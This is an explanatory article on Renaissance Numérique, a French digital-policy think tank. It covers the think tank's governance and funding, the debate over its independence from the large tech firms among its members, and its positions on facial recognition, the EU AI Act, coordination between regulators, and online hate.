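# Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy and AI

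## What is Renaissance Numérique, and how independent is it?

Renaissance Numérique is a French think tank on digital policy. It is based in Paris and is an association loi 1901, the standard French legal form for a non-profit. Most of its members are organisations, including large technology companies, law firms, charities, trade federations and universities. Members pay an annual fee, meet in working groups and produce reports, short policy notes and opinion pieces, which the association publishes on its website and sends to French and European policymakers. By its own count, it had 20 publications and 22 events in 2025. The association is also the main source of information about how it works.

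Renaissance Numérique has given two dates for its founding, 2005 and 2007. Its annual report published in July 2026, *Rapport d'activité 2025*, gives 2005. *Rapport d'activité 2024* gives the same year and adds that the founders wanted to inform public debate, notably with a first white paper on the digital divide. But *The think tank dedicated to the digital transformation of our society* (2024), a slide deck for prospective members, gives 2007, as does the association's February 2025 report on AI governance. Renaissance Numérique does not explain the discrepancy. 2005 is the better choice because both annual reports and the current website use it, though the original registration notice would be firmer evidence.

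The association works on five themes: online democracy, fundamental rights and freedoms, governance and geopolitics, inclusion, and sustainability. Much of this work responds to particular laws and institutions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to risk. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms must handle illegal content and the risks the platforms create. Arcom regulates broadcasting and online communication in France and has duties under the DSA. The CNIL is the French data protection authority. The Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, followed earlier international meetings on AI at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

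Renaissance Numérique's *Our activities* page lists three working groups for 2026, one on the strategic autonomy of Europe's quantum infrastructure, one on the protection of minors online and public health, and one on the environmental sustainability of digital technology.

Samuel Le Goff, a consulting director at the firm CommStrat, is president of Renaissance Numérique. He took over in 2024 from Nicolas Vanbremeersch, who heads the agency Spintank. Le Goff called the handover gentle, though unplanned and quick. Jean-François Lucas runs the office as *délégué général*, or general manager. Le Goff and Lucas still held their posts in mid-2026. *Formulaire d’adhésion* (2026), the membership form from June, lists Lucas as the contact, and Le Goff signed the annual report published in July.

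Under Renaissance Numérique's *Statuts modifiés de l’association* (2025), the members elect a board of 12 to 18 people for three years. The board chooses the president, who may run for re-election once, and a bureau of at most seven people that steers strategy. The board also sets the fees and decides who may join and whom to expel. A third of the members can call an extraordinary assembly and propose a motion of no confidence in the president, which needs a majority of the membership to pass.

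### How a report comes about

Each publication starts with a working group that must include several member organisations. The group sets a working hypothesis and reviews the scientific literature. It then gathers its own material through interviews, hearings, observation or surveys, and participants from different disciplines analyse the results together. The association looks for a mix of sectors, organisation sizes and academic fields, and Le Goff writes that nothing can be published unless diverse stakeholders have taken part.

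Renaissance Numérique calls this method "à caractère scientifique" (scientific in character), which is a little generous, because the steps it describes include no outside review of drafts, and the recommendations come from discussion among members as well as from data. Still, a big report takes a lot of work. The October 2025 report on AI literacy took nearly a year and involved about thirty participants and 26 hearings. A senior executive of the telecoms company Orange and the president of the Internet Society's French chapter led the group together, which gives some idea of how businesses and non-profits share the work.

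Members have a say in reports, and the association also runs private meetings for them, the *Rencontres OFF*, with the people who make digital policy. Guests in 2025 included Arcom president Martin Ajdari; Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy for the Paris summit; and the head of digital affairs at the Interior Ministry. In its 2024 deck for prospective members, Renaissance Numérique advertised these meetings as a "privileged dialogue" with policymakers.

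### Members, votes and money

In May 2026 the association had 46 members: 20 companies, 10 public or academic bodies, 8 associations, cooperatives and federations, and 8 law firms. Each member has one vote, however much it pays. The associations group includes Wikimédia France and the child-protection charity e-Enfance, but also Numeum and Fevad, which are trade bodies for digital companies and online retailers.

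Renaissance Numérique's *Règlement intérieur* (2025), its internal rules of 14 May 2025, sets annual fees from 200 to 20,000 euros. A company with French turnover of 100 million euros or more pays 20,000 euros, one with 10 to 20 million pays 6,000, and one with 1 to 5 million pays 2,000. Non-profits pay less at every step down to a budget of half a million euros. The maximum is 12,500 euros for those that are funded mainly by commercial activity or have mostly corporate members, and 8,000 for ordinary associations. Academics who join in their own name pay 200. Any company with worldwide turnover above one billion euros pays at least 5,000, however small its French turnover.

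People from regulators, ministries or international organisations whose employers cannot join can become associate members. They pay nothing and can take part in working groups, but they cannot vote or attend the *Rencontres OFF*.

Renaissance Numérique reports resources of 279,919 euros for 2025 and states that no member's fee exceeds 7.12% of that total. Both figures were probably carried over from the 2024 report, which gives the same total, to the euro, and the same percentage, though the two years could match by chance. Renaissance Numérique's *About us* page also still assigns the sum to 2024. The association says it publishes its accounts on its website, and the 2025 balance sheet should settle the matter. Until then, 279,919 euros is best read as the budget in a typical recent year.

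### The dispute over independence

In his editorial for the 2025 annual report, Renaissance Numérique's president, Le Goff, writes that observers sometimes take the think tank for an offshoot of the Macron camp and sometimes for the voice of the "GAFAM" (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) or other business interests. He says they assume a think tank can only be a front for lobbying. He does not name these observers, so the reader has only his account of their criticism. He argues that French public life centres on the state and that France has few organisations free of public, partisan and economic interests, so people place an unfamiliar kind of organisation in a category they already know.

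There is little evidence for the suspicion that Renaissance Numérique is politically dependent. Some of the suspicion may come from the name, since Emmanuel Macron's party has also called itself Renaissance since 2022. Renaissance Numérique's *Frequently asked questions* page says that the think tank has had its name since 2005, takes no public subsidies and admits neither parties nor trade unions. Members who become visibly active in politics in connection with its work give up their positions in the think tank. Its officers meet ministers and presidential advisers, as do those of any French policy organisation that the government listens to.

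Le Goff answers the commercial version of the question by pointing partly to the mix of members, whose convictions he describes as varied and sometimes opposed, and partly to rules adopted in 2025. The members approved new statutes on 18 March, and internal rules and an ethics charter followed on 14 May. Claude Kirchner, who chairs France's national advisory committee on digital ethics, helped the association prepare the charter. According to Le Goff, the people who run the association and its working groups must declare conflicts of interest, and funders have no right to oversee the content of its work.

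Renaissance Numérique's *Charte Déontologique* (2025) supports the first of those two claims. Board members and leaders of working groups must avoid conflicts of interest and declare to the general manager any private interest that could create one. However, the charter does not require him to publish the declarations, and it does not require a member with a conflict to leave the room. The association's own governing body decides the penalty for a breach, which can be as severe as expulsion.

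The second claim, about funders, appears in Le Goff's editorial and again in the annual report, but not in the statutes, the internal rules or the charter. The closest provisions are a charter article forbidding any action meant to compromise the independence, neutrality, transparency or diversity of publications, and a ban on giving or taking money in return for an advantage. A member could invoke these against a funder who pressed for changes to a draft. But the charter also requires members to keep internal discussions, opinions and decisions confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone has done so.

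The 7.12% figure is almost certainly the top fee expressed as a share of the budget, since 20,000 euros is 7.14% of 279,919 euros, a difference that rounding could explain. Nothing in the 2025 rules limits a member's share of the budget, so the percentage would rise if the budget shrank. The figure also covers only one member at a time, whereas the charge is about an industry.

Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat all have representatives among the members. If each paid the top fee of 20,000 euros, the six would bring in 120,000 euros, about 43% of resources. This is an upper bound, since the annual report does not list fees by member. In *La représentation des intérêts des GAFAM depuis 2020* (2025), the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which keeps the French lobbying register, puts Apple's 2022 French turnover at about 225 million euros, Google's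 at 725 million and Microsoft's at 3 billion. All three are well past the threshold for the top fee. The other three belong to groups with worldwide turnover far above one billion euros, so they owe at least 5,000 euros each. If the association applies its own scale, the six therefore bring in at least roughly 75,000 euros, about 27% of resources.

| Firms counted | Fees assumed | Total (euros) | Share of 279,919 euros |
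|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 20,000 each | 120,000 | 43% |
| All six | 20,000 for Google, Microsoft and Apple; 5,000 for the others | 75,000 | 27% |
| Five, without Snapchat | 20,000 each | 100,000 | 36% |
| Five, without Snapchat | 20,000 for Google, Microsoft and Apple; 5,000 for the others | 70,000 | 25% |

The rows without Snapchat fit 2025 better, because Renaissance Numérique announced Snapchat's arrival only on 3 December 2025. With or without Snapchat, a handful of large platforms and device makers probably supplies between a quarter and two fifths of the money.

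Renaissance Numérique also receives sponsorship on top of its fees. Under its internal rules, a member who proposes a joint event is expected to contribute to the cost as far as possible, through a fixed charge for using the think tank's brand and a variable charge for its work. Renaissance Numérique keeps the right to oversee the programme and the speakers. It held a seminar with Facebook in 2021 and an event with Microsoft at the Paris summit. Its annual report gives no sum for the Microsoft event.

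A share of that size does not give the companies control through votes. Renaissance Numérique points out that at the start of 2026 the GAFAM companies had four of the 45 votes in the general assembly and one of the 14 seats on the board, held by Microsoft's head of government affairs in France. Counting only GAFAM slightly understates the platforms' share because it leaves out TikTok and Snapchat, but even six votes out of 46 is only 13%. The six firms are also rivals, and nothing suggests that they act as a bloc. The board's treasurer runs e-Enfance, an organisation with good reason to be hard on platforms.

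Money can bring influence without votes, though. An office that runs on about 280,000 euros a year would have noticeably less money if one top-rate member left, and would struggle to survive if five or six did. A small staff would know this without being threatened. The representatives of Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and TikTok also all work in government affairs or public policy, so influencing digital regulation is their job. None of this proves that any of them has skewed a text. The plausible worry is that this influence may subtly affect which subjects the association picks and how far it pushes recommendations that would cost its larger members money. Its positions are the place to look for signs of this.

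HATVP's findings, however, suggest that the big firms don't need a front, since they would presumably lobby less in their own names if they did. All five GAFAM companies mostly approach officials directly. Google filed 184 of the 247 lobbying activity sheets that concerned it between 2020 and 2024, and outside firms and federations filed the rest. A think tank can instead offer such companies a place in discussions with charities and academics, and a private hour with a regulator.

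### Is it a lobby in law?

French law treats an organisation as a lobbyist when contacting officials to influence public decisions is a main or regular activity of one of its officers, employees or members. "Regular" means at least ten contacts in twelve months, according to the law firm CMS's *Interest representation and lobbying in France*. The HATVP used to classify think tanks as lobbyists automatically. The Institut Montaigne, another French think tank, challenged this in court, and on 14 October 2024 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled that publishing research and promoting the resulting proposals does not in itself make an organisation a lobbyist. Under the ruling, which appears in the HATVP's *Répertoire des représentants d’intérêts Lignes directrices* (2025), the authority must decide whether a think tank defends an interest by examining its funding, its governance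 and how it carries out its studies.

Renaissance Numérique says it is on the French and EU lobbying registers but is not a lobby. It says it represents no interests and drafts no amendments. Two years earlier, it told prospective members that it "defends the interests of civil society" before decision-makers and systematically shares its recommendations with them, particularly while they are drafting laws. The two accounts are consistent only if the interests it says it doesn't represent are private ones.

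The anti-corruption group Transparency International France is concerned that think tanks active enough to qualify for the lobbying register can now stay off it by citing their governance and funding. Its *Proposition de question écrite* (2025) is a draft parliamentary question about changing the decree behind the register. Renaissance Numérique could try the same argument, but says it has stayed on the register, which obliges it to declare each year what it lobbied for, which kinds of officials it approached and roughly how much it spent.

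## What has it argued about facial recognition and the EU AI Act?

Renaissance Numérique began work on facial recognition in autumn 2019. French authorities already used the technology at border gates and had tried it at the Nice carnival. Five French legal texts expressly allowed it in particular systems and 25 ruled it out in others, but no general law dealt with it. The think tank set up a working group and ran a survey with the polling institute Ifop. Only 18% of the 2,007 adults surveyed felt well enough informed about facial recognition to have a precise opinion on how society should use it. On 19 December 2019, the think tank held a conference at the National Assembly with the deputy Jean-Michel Mis.

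### A ban, a moratorium or trials

Renaissance Numérique's *Reconnaissance faciale* (2020), the conference proceedings, records a sharp disagreement. Arthur Messaud, a lawyer at the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, presented an open letter from 80 organisations asking the government and parliament to ban all use of facial recognition for security purposes. He cited the EU directive on police data, which allows the police to identify people by biometric data only when absolutely necessary. He said the projects under discussion did not meet this test because they would speed up work that people already did, such as tailing a suspect or checking passports, so an alternative existed in each case.

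Messaud also made a political argument. The police do not have enough officers to follow everyone, and he believes automation would remove the protection against abuse that this shortage provides.

Jean Lessi, secretary general of the CNIL, replied that his authority had not yet seen every possible use, such as a police search just after a crime, and would keep judging case by case. John Frank of Microsoft cited the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, in which British police had 12,000 hours of video to review and, he said, could not have identified the two Russian agents without machines. If he is right, people could not do the work alone in at least one kind of case. But the police were searching recordings after a crime, so the example does little to justify scanning a crowd live.

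Others wanted to postpone the decision. The deputy Albane Gaillot called for a moratorium and a citizens' debate. Cédric O, then the minister for digital affairs, personally favoured trials of six months to a year, monitored by civil society and researchers, with the results made public.

### The case for European standards

Renaissance Numérique's June 2020 report, *Reconnaissance faciale*, argues for a European system of standards rather than a ban or moratorium. It treats facial recognition as a family of technologies with different risks, since unlocking a phone differs from picking a stranger out of a crowd. All of these technologies produce a probability that two faces match, which a person then has to interpret.

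Renaissance Numérique starts from existing law, which it considers fairly complete. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent or an important public interest. The police directive and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights add further limits. *Facial recognition*, the report's English summary (Fernandez, Galissaire and colleagues, 2020), gives examples of the rights at stake, such as the right to education, which a pupil could invoke if facial recognition at the gate were the only way into school.

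Renaissance Numérique argues that countries apply this law unevenly and often too late. Germany and the Netherlands had used a GDPR exception for scientific research, while France allowed such research only for public bodies. Regulators were short of staff, and only five of the 28 national authorities enforcing the GDPR had more than ten technical specialists. Courts check whether a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, but usually only after someone has sued. La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, persuaded a Marseille court to annul a regional plan for facial recognition at two high schools. Renaissance Numérique doubts that society should depend on associations having the time and money to bring such cases.

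Meanwhile, the market had its own standard, a ranking of facial recognition algorithms tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST counts false matches and missed matches, measures speed, and checks how accuracy varies with age, sex and place of birth. European public buyers had started to ask in their tenders whether a product appeared in the ranking. Europe's standards body, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), could not compete, because it has a small budget and no equivalent of the millions of biometric records that NIST gets from the FBI and other US agencies.

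Renaissance Numérique sees two faults in this arrangement besides the dependence on the United States. NIST's criteria are purely technical, so a system can score well and still be used in a way that violates people's rights. NIST also ranks products without passing or failing them, so buyers have to guess whether the top 100 or the top 500 are good enough.

The European standards would keep NIST's measures but add minimum scores, which would rise as the technology improved. Their legal part would require every deployment, including trials, to have a basis in law, serve a genuine public interest, leave the core of each right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. A new body would bring together CEN, the national data protection authorities, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and national defenders of rights to write the standards. Independent auditors would certify products against them.

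Standards are voluntary, so the report proposes enforcing them through public procurement. Public authorities would buy only certified systems, whatever the level of risk, and Renaissance Numérique expects manufacturers to eventually use the same standard for private customers.

Certification has a weakness here because it applies to a product, whereas necessity and proportionality depend on where and why someone uses it. An auditor can measure how often an algorithm confuses two faces, but cannot tell in advance whether a particular school needs a camera at its gate. La Quadrature du Net and the CNIL were arguing about that second question. The report states that use must be exceptional and that an alternative should always be preferred, which is close to Messaud's premise, but it does not specify who would enforce this before a deployment.

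The standards proposal also had support in the industry. At the conference, a director of IDEMIA, a French supplier of the technology, had said that Europe badly lacked independent evaluators, and a Thales vice-president had described the NIST ranking as a knock-out criterion in public tenders. The report's working group had 13 members. Seven came from companies (three from Orange and one each from Google, Microsoft, SAP and La Poste), three were lawyers at business law firms, two were academics and one was a consultant. None came from a rights organisation, although the think tank consulted civil society through interviews and the conference. A group with this membership was unlikely to recommend a ban, but compulsory certification for every public contract would still have been a real burden on suppliers.

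### France, Britain and the law since

In February 2021 Renaissance Numérique held a private seminar for about fifty people with the British Embassy in Paris and the law firm Pinsent Masons, two of whose lawyers had co-written the 2020 report. The think tank's note on the seminar, *Regulation of facial recognition technologies* (2021), describes Britain as much readier than France to use the technology for surveillance. British police had scanned crowds against real watchlists, and some supermarkets checked customers against lists of suspects, while France had mostly kept to limited trials with volunteers. When British judges objected, they generally objected to the handling of data or to discrimination, and seldom to police use itself.

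The seminar moved the think tank's position towards checking each use of facial recognition. Participants suggested that independent bodies assess systems case by case, before and after deployment, and the note concludes that this is part of the solution. This partly addresses the weakness in the 2020 plan. The note's French version, Renaissance Numérique's *Encadrement des technologies de reconnaissance faciale* (2021), lists the main speakers, including people from the European Commission, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Microsoft.

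French senators Marc-Philippe Daubresse, Arnaud de Belenet and Jérôme Durain later adopted the idea of trials, proposing a three-year experimental law in May 2022 with strict limits and independent evaluation. The Senate passed a bill along these lines in June 2023, but the National Assembly did not take it up. Parliament had already passed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed trials of software to detect events such as crowd surges in video footage, but excluded facial recognition. When the AI Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, France still had no law allowing the police to use live facial recognition in public, which the Act requires before they can use its exceptions. La Quadrature du Net has not won its ban, since police can still compare a suspect's photo with those in the criminal records database.

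### The 2021 contribution on the AI Act

The debate moved to EU level in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. On 10 June, Renaissance Numérique held a seminar on the proposal with Facebook and a Grenoble university chair on AI law. About forty people took part, and the opening speakers included a Commission official, a lawyer from the free-expression group Article 19 and a researcher from the Fundamental Rights Agency. The think tank and the chair then wrote a paper on it, Renaissance Numérique's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in August 2021. Many of the paper's points are views expressed by "some participants", so not all of them are firm positions of the two organisations.

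The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and prohibited four practices. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, had to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and risk management. Chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems were subject to a duty to inform people, and most of the rest had few restrictions. Renaissance Numérique welcomed a common European framework and found the risk levels clear in theory, but expected problems in practice.

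The draft AI Act defined AI partly through an annex of techniques: machine learning, systems based on logic and knowledge, and statistical methods. The Commission alone could revise the list, although Parliament and the Council could object or withdraw the power. Renaissance Numérique wanted a more open procedure in which companies, researchers and others could propose changes through the planned European AI Board. The final text of 2024 dropped the annex, and with it the Commission's power to revise the list. It defines an AI system by what it does, chiefly inferring from its inputs how to generate outputs.

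Two of the prohibitions covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, where these caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Renaissance Numérique warned that likely harm is hard to assess and that regulators might ban a useful system that had hurt nobody. It also made the opposite argument, that a system may look harmless at first and become dangerous through later uses, which is a reason to act early. The 2024 Act still covers harm that has not yet happened, which someone must predict, but now requires that it be "significant harm" and reasonably likely.

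The draft AI Act prohibited social scoring by public authorities or anyone acting for them. They could not rate people's trustworthiness and then treat them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour. Renaissance Numérique pointed out that private companies could still do this on their own account, and asked for clearer conditions. The 2024 Act extends the ban to private companies but leaves the conditions much as they were.

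Real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. The draft AI Act banned it only for police use in public spaces, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and locating suspects in 32 categories of crime, from murder and terrorism to swindling and product piracy. Renaissance Numérique objected that these exceptions covered much of ordinary police work and could leave the ban with little substance. It asked the Commission to justify the list and noted that the EU's two data protection bodies wanted a stronger ban, but it did not ask for a total ban itself.

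The final Act cuts the list to 16 categories of offences, dropping fraud, corruption and counterfeiting, and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and register the system. As in the draft, the ban applies only to live use by police, so searching recorded footage is a high-risk activity with its own safeguards. The Act also adds prohibitions, including one on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage.

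Facebook's involvement in the seminar had no obvious influence on these objections. Extending the social scoring ban to private companies would place more obligations on businesses, and narrowing the police exceptions would not benefit a social network. Companies would benefit more from the requested consultation and flexibility, but regulators and academics often want these too.

### High-risk systems, regulators and sandboxes

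The rest of the contribution is about making the law work. Renaissance Numérique saw the "high-risk" label as covering both systems that can injure people through ordinary use and systems that threaten fundamental rights when misused, and suggested assessing the two differently. It was also unclear whether the Commission would need evidence of actual harm, or only of risk, before adding a use to the list. The Commission could add uses only within eight fixed areas, which gave companies certainty but might leave out uses nobody had foreseen.

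Renaissance Numérique wanted the AI Act's governance to avoid the problems seen under the GDPR. National authorities had disagreed about who should lead and how to interpret the text, and governments had given them new duties with little new money. The think tank expected data protection authorities to play a leading role under the AI Act, but said product safety requires other skills. It proposed "regulatory hubs" to bring these kinds of expertise together. It also wanted the European AI Board to be more independent, because the draft had the Commission chairing the board, setting its agenda and approving its rules.

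Some of the draft's requirements looked impossible to meet. It called for training data "free of errors and complete", which nobody can guarantee for systems that search for patterns in huge unstructured datasets. Impact assessments had no settled method, and it was unclear whether they should examine the system alone or the wider process around it. A wider assessment would protect rights better but could produce a lot of irrelevant data.

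Renaissance Numérique saw regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, as a useful way for both sides to learn. Its models were a network of eleven financial regulators launched by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Norwegian data protection authority's sandbox, which publishes its methods and results as it goes along.

| Subject | What Renaissance Numérique sought in 2021 | What the 2024 Act provides |
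|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Clearer criteria and more room for unforeseen uses | The Commission can add uses within eight areas; a new area needs new legislation. Some listed systems escape the label if they pose no significant risk |
| European AI Board | More independence from the Commission | A member state's representative chairs it; the Commission provides the secretariat and has no vote |
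| National regulators | Enough staff and money, and clear cooperation | States must fund them adequately. Police, border and justice uses go to data protection authorities or equally independent bodies |
| Training data | A requirement that developers can meet | Data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Impact assessments | Public results | Public bodies and some companies must assess effects on rights; public bodies register a summary |
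| Remedies | Stronger redress for people whose rights a system violates | A right to complain to a regulator and to get an explanation of some decisions |
| Sandboxes | A common European approach | At least one per country, under common rules from the Commission |

The final text moved closer to the contribution on most of these points, though least on the high-risk areas. Many others, including the EU's two data protection bodies, had made the same criticisms, so the similarity isn't evidence that the contribution influenced the text.

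### Making the laws work together

The AI Act was one of five big EU digital laws adopted in three years, and by the time it passed, Renaissance Numérique had turned to how they fit together. That was the theme of its 15-page 2024 paper, *Politique numérique de l'UE : l'heure de la cohérence a sonné* ("the hour of coherence has struck"). In May 2025 it published a note on interregulation, or organised cooperation between regulators whose powers overlap on the same digital service. For the note, it interviewed people including the heads of the CNIL, Arcom, the telecoms regulator Arcep and the competition authority.

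Renaissance Numérique (2025) first explains why the GDPR worked comparatively well. The GDPR dealt with one kind of data, France had a single, experienced regulator for it, and the national authorities had cooperated since the 1990s. The Commission stayed in the background.

None of this holds for the newer laws. They require regulators to weigh privacy against competition, copyright and the free flow of data. Several authorities can be responsible in one country, and their counterparts abroad may be different kinds of bodies. For example, the DSA's national coordinator is a telecoms and energy regulator in Germany, a consumer protection authority in Latvia and Arcom in France. Power has also moved to Brussels. By the note's count, the GDPR provides for two delegated acts (rules by which the Commission can fill in or amend details of a law) and the AI Act for twelve, though an earlier passage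 wrongly gives the GDPR none.

In France, an April 2025 decree put at least twenty bodies from the prime minister's services and seven ministries into a national coordination network alongside the independent regulators. Renaissance Numérique worries that power is shifting from those regulators to ministries without public debate. It nevertheless rejects a single digital agency, an idea under discussion in Germany, because a merger could destroy each regulator's knowledge of its own sector.

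Its ten proposals are therefore mostly about cooperation. Regulators should be able to reuse each other's investigation findings, plan inspections together, publish their decisions in one place and agree on definitions of terms such as "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). A single online platform would direct complaints from consumers and companies to the right authority. French regulators would agree on a common position before meetings in Brussels, and national experience would inform European decisions. The note also proposes a European diploma in digital expertise.

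Another proposal is that legislators estimate what each law will cost businesses of different sizes. In the note's example, a transport company that puts its tickets online and verifies customers' identity documents spends 1,000 staff hours and 500,000 euros on regulatory work, then 400,000 to 2 million euros on litigation, over as much as five years. Renaissance Numérique cites no source alongside these figures, so they are best read as an illustration.

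The note is more favorable to large companies than the work on facial recognition was. It calls for joint hearings of the technology giants, which could mean closer scrutiny, but it also states that European regulation can only work in partnership with big companies. Several of those companies pay the think tank's top fees. The regulators interviewed for the note mostly shared the view that authorities and companies have complementary roles, so the idea doesn't come only from companies. However, the note includes little about what regulators should do when a company refuses to cooperate.

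The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its prohibitions and AI literacy duty have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most remaining duties and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, which would postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in those products. For high-risk systems, the consolidated regulation is a safer guide to the dates than the 2024 text.

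In its May 2025 note, Renaissance Numérique shared the Commission's concern about compliance costs, but wrote that nobody could undo the balance struck in the laws of 2022 to 2024 and asked regulators to make those laws work as they stood. The note came six months before the omnibus, so it cannot be treated as a position on that proposal.

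## What does it propose on online hate, disinformation and AI literacy?

Renaissance Numérique's work on online hate began after the Paris attacks of January 2015, when gunmen killed staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo and shoppers at a kosher supermarket. Some politicians wanted to block websites and punish hate speech more heavily when it appeared online. The think tank thought censorship would push people with hateful views into hidden parts of the internet and confirm their belief that they were being silenced. It wanted ordinary citizens to answer them instead.

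### Seriously

Renaissance Numérique's first plan, set out in a concept note called *Contre discours* that seems to date from April 2015, was to have volunteers respond to online hate. When a user reported a racist, antisemitic or Islamophobic message, the platform would alert a volunteer, who would start a conversation with the person who wrote it. The volunteer could draw on fact-checks and on advice from psychologists and sociologists. Renaissance Numérique wrote that Susan Benesch, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center, had proved that counter-speech by independent individuals was the most effective answer to hate, but cited no particular study.

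On Seriously, a website that officially opened in July 2017, the person who had seen a hateful message wrote the reply. Renaissance Numérique's *Seriously* (2021) describes three stages. The site first gives users facts and figures to frame the debate, then expert advice on the emotional side of the exchange, and then videos, images or studies to illustrate their argument. The reply can be rational, neutral or humorous.

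Suppose, for example, that a user sees a stranger's comment under a news story claiming that French Jews invent the antisemitism they complain about. The user looks for a figure and finds that the police recorded 808 antisemitic acts in 2015. Following the advice on tone, the user avoids insults and asks where the stranger's claim comes from, then posts the figure with a chart or a short video. The stranger may not change their mind, but others reading the thread will see a calm answer.

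The case for this approach rests on the limits of the law. In *Taking action against hate on the Internet in a collaborative society*, the note that accompanied the launch, Isaac, Vaziaga and Fedida (2017) argue that courts and reporting tools struggle with most online hate because it is rude, insulting or conspiratorial but not clearly illegal. This is a good reason to look beyond removal, but it doesn't show that replying works. They also cite the votes for Donald Trump and Brexit as evidence that fact-checking has had little effect. The evidence is weak, but the claim seems inconsistent with a method that starts from facts.

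Renaissance Numérique tested an organised version on 7 January 2017, the second anniversary of the attacks. Several associations monitored Twitter accounts and Facebook pages, promoted positive posts and replied together to people who were spreading hate. They did it again on 5 May, which the note calls a quiet time, although it was two days before the second round of a presidential election. Isaac and colleagues write that the first day's results convinced them, but do not give the results.

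About a hundred associations and experts worked on Seriously, including SOS Racisme, SOS Homophobie and people from the Council of Europe. *Seriously*, a launch notice from the partner charity e-Enfance, adds that Facebook, Google, Twitter and the 11 January Fund contributed to the project's development. Isaac and colleagues say that the mix of public and private money protected the project's independence. They also write that web companies will always prefer supporting counter-speech to censoring. Counter-speech does leave much of the work to users. But SOS Racisme was taking the same companies to court over their moderation at about that time, so not all the partners were friendly to the platforms.

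Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Seriously's effect. Paris Peace Forum's *Seriously* (2018) notes that a September 2017 report by the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe listed the site among good practices. The report came out two months after the site's official launch, which was too soon to judge how it worked.

Renaissance Numérique sat on the French advisory committee of the Online Civil Courage Initiative, a programme run by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, and funded by Facebook. ISD's review of the programme, *Promouvoir le civisme en ligne face aux malveillances à l'ère du numérique* (Gatewood, Boyer and colleagues, 2020), also funded by Facebook, counts 45 counter-speech campaigns that reached nearly 60 million people. Reach does not show whether the campaigns changed people's behaviour, and the review acknowledges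 that many associations lack the money and expertise for a rigorous evaluation.

In 2021 Renaissance Numérique announced that it had handed Seriously to the CEMÉA, a French popular education movement. The CEMÉA planned to include the tool in courses for teachers, youth workers and other educators, and in workshops for young people. The announcement gives no number of people trained. Renaissance Numérique promised to stay involved, but its 2025 annual report does not mention Seriously. It is unclear whether the CEMÉA still uses the tool.

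### The Avia law and the Digital Services Act

Laetitia Avia, a deputy from Macron's party, wanted platforms to act much faster. In July 2019 she told the National Assembly that society should not tolerate online what it does not tolerate in the street (Assemblée nationale, 2019). Her bill required large platforms to remove manifestly hateful content within 24 hours of a report and created a new offence for failing to do so. Some evidence supported her, including in the Seriously note. When three anti-discrimination groups tested the platforms' reporting tools in 2016, they found the companies unresponsive and opaque.

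Renaissance Numérique opposed the bill, and Internet Without Borders names it among seven organisations that jointly warned of the risks to freedoms. The signatories objected that the bill would give large platforms more control over public speech and judges less. They also feared that smaller sites would come to depend on the largest companies' moderation tools. CNNum (2019), the national digital council that advises the government, had made a similar point about competition in March, since the biggest firms already had the staff and technology to comply.

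This opposition was convenient for the platform companies among the think tank's members, which would have faced the new offence. But La Quadrature du Net (2019) lists other critics of the bill: the national human rights commission (CNCDH), the bar council, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and Inter-LGBT, a federation representing some of the people the bill was supposed to protect.

The Constitutional Council struck down most of the law on 18 June 2020, including the 24-hour rule. It also struck down a rule giving websites one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material on the authorities' demand. LDH, which opposed the law, stresses in *La loi Avia, un désastre annoncé* (2021) that no judge would have ruled before the removal in either case. Platforms would also have had good reason to delete lawful posts to be safe, because they would have had a day to decide and faced a large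 fine for getting it wrong.

The law's specialised prosecutor's office and its Observatory on Online Hate survived. Arcom's predecessor, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), set up the observatory in July 2020 to track how online hate develops. Renaissance Numérique is a member, alongside platforms, associations, public bodies and researchers. The observatory can study and discuss the problem but not impose penalties.

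Two weeks after the ruling, Pershan (2020), writing for Renaissance Numérique, urged EU lawmakers working on the DSA to look beyond the removal of posts and take account of different kinds of platforms and moderation. In the French version, the think tank criticises politicians in France and Germany for designing their laws around Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, although toxic content spreads between platforms. A regulator should therefore examine how a service moderates content, not just how many users it has.

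France legislated again in 2021, ahead of the DSA, and the government consulted on a decree setting the number of visitors above which a platform would have duties. Renaissance Numérique replied that visitor numbers may be a poor criterion and that national thresholds could complicate harmonisation within the EU. It warned that rushing to get ahead of European law could weaken regulation, and asked for the CSA to have enough time and resources to do its job.

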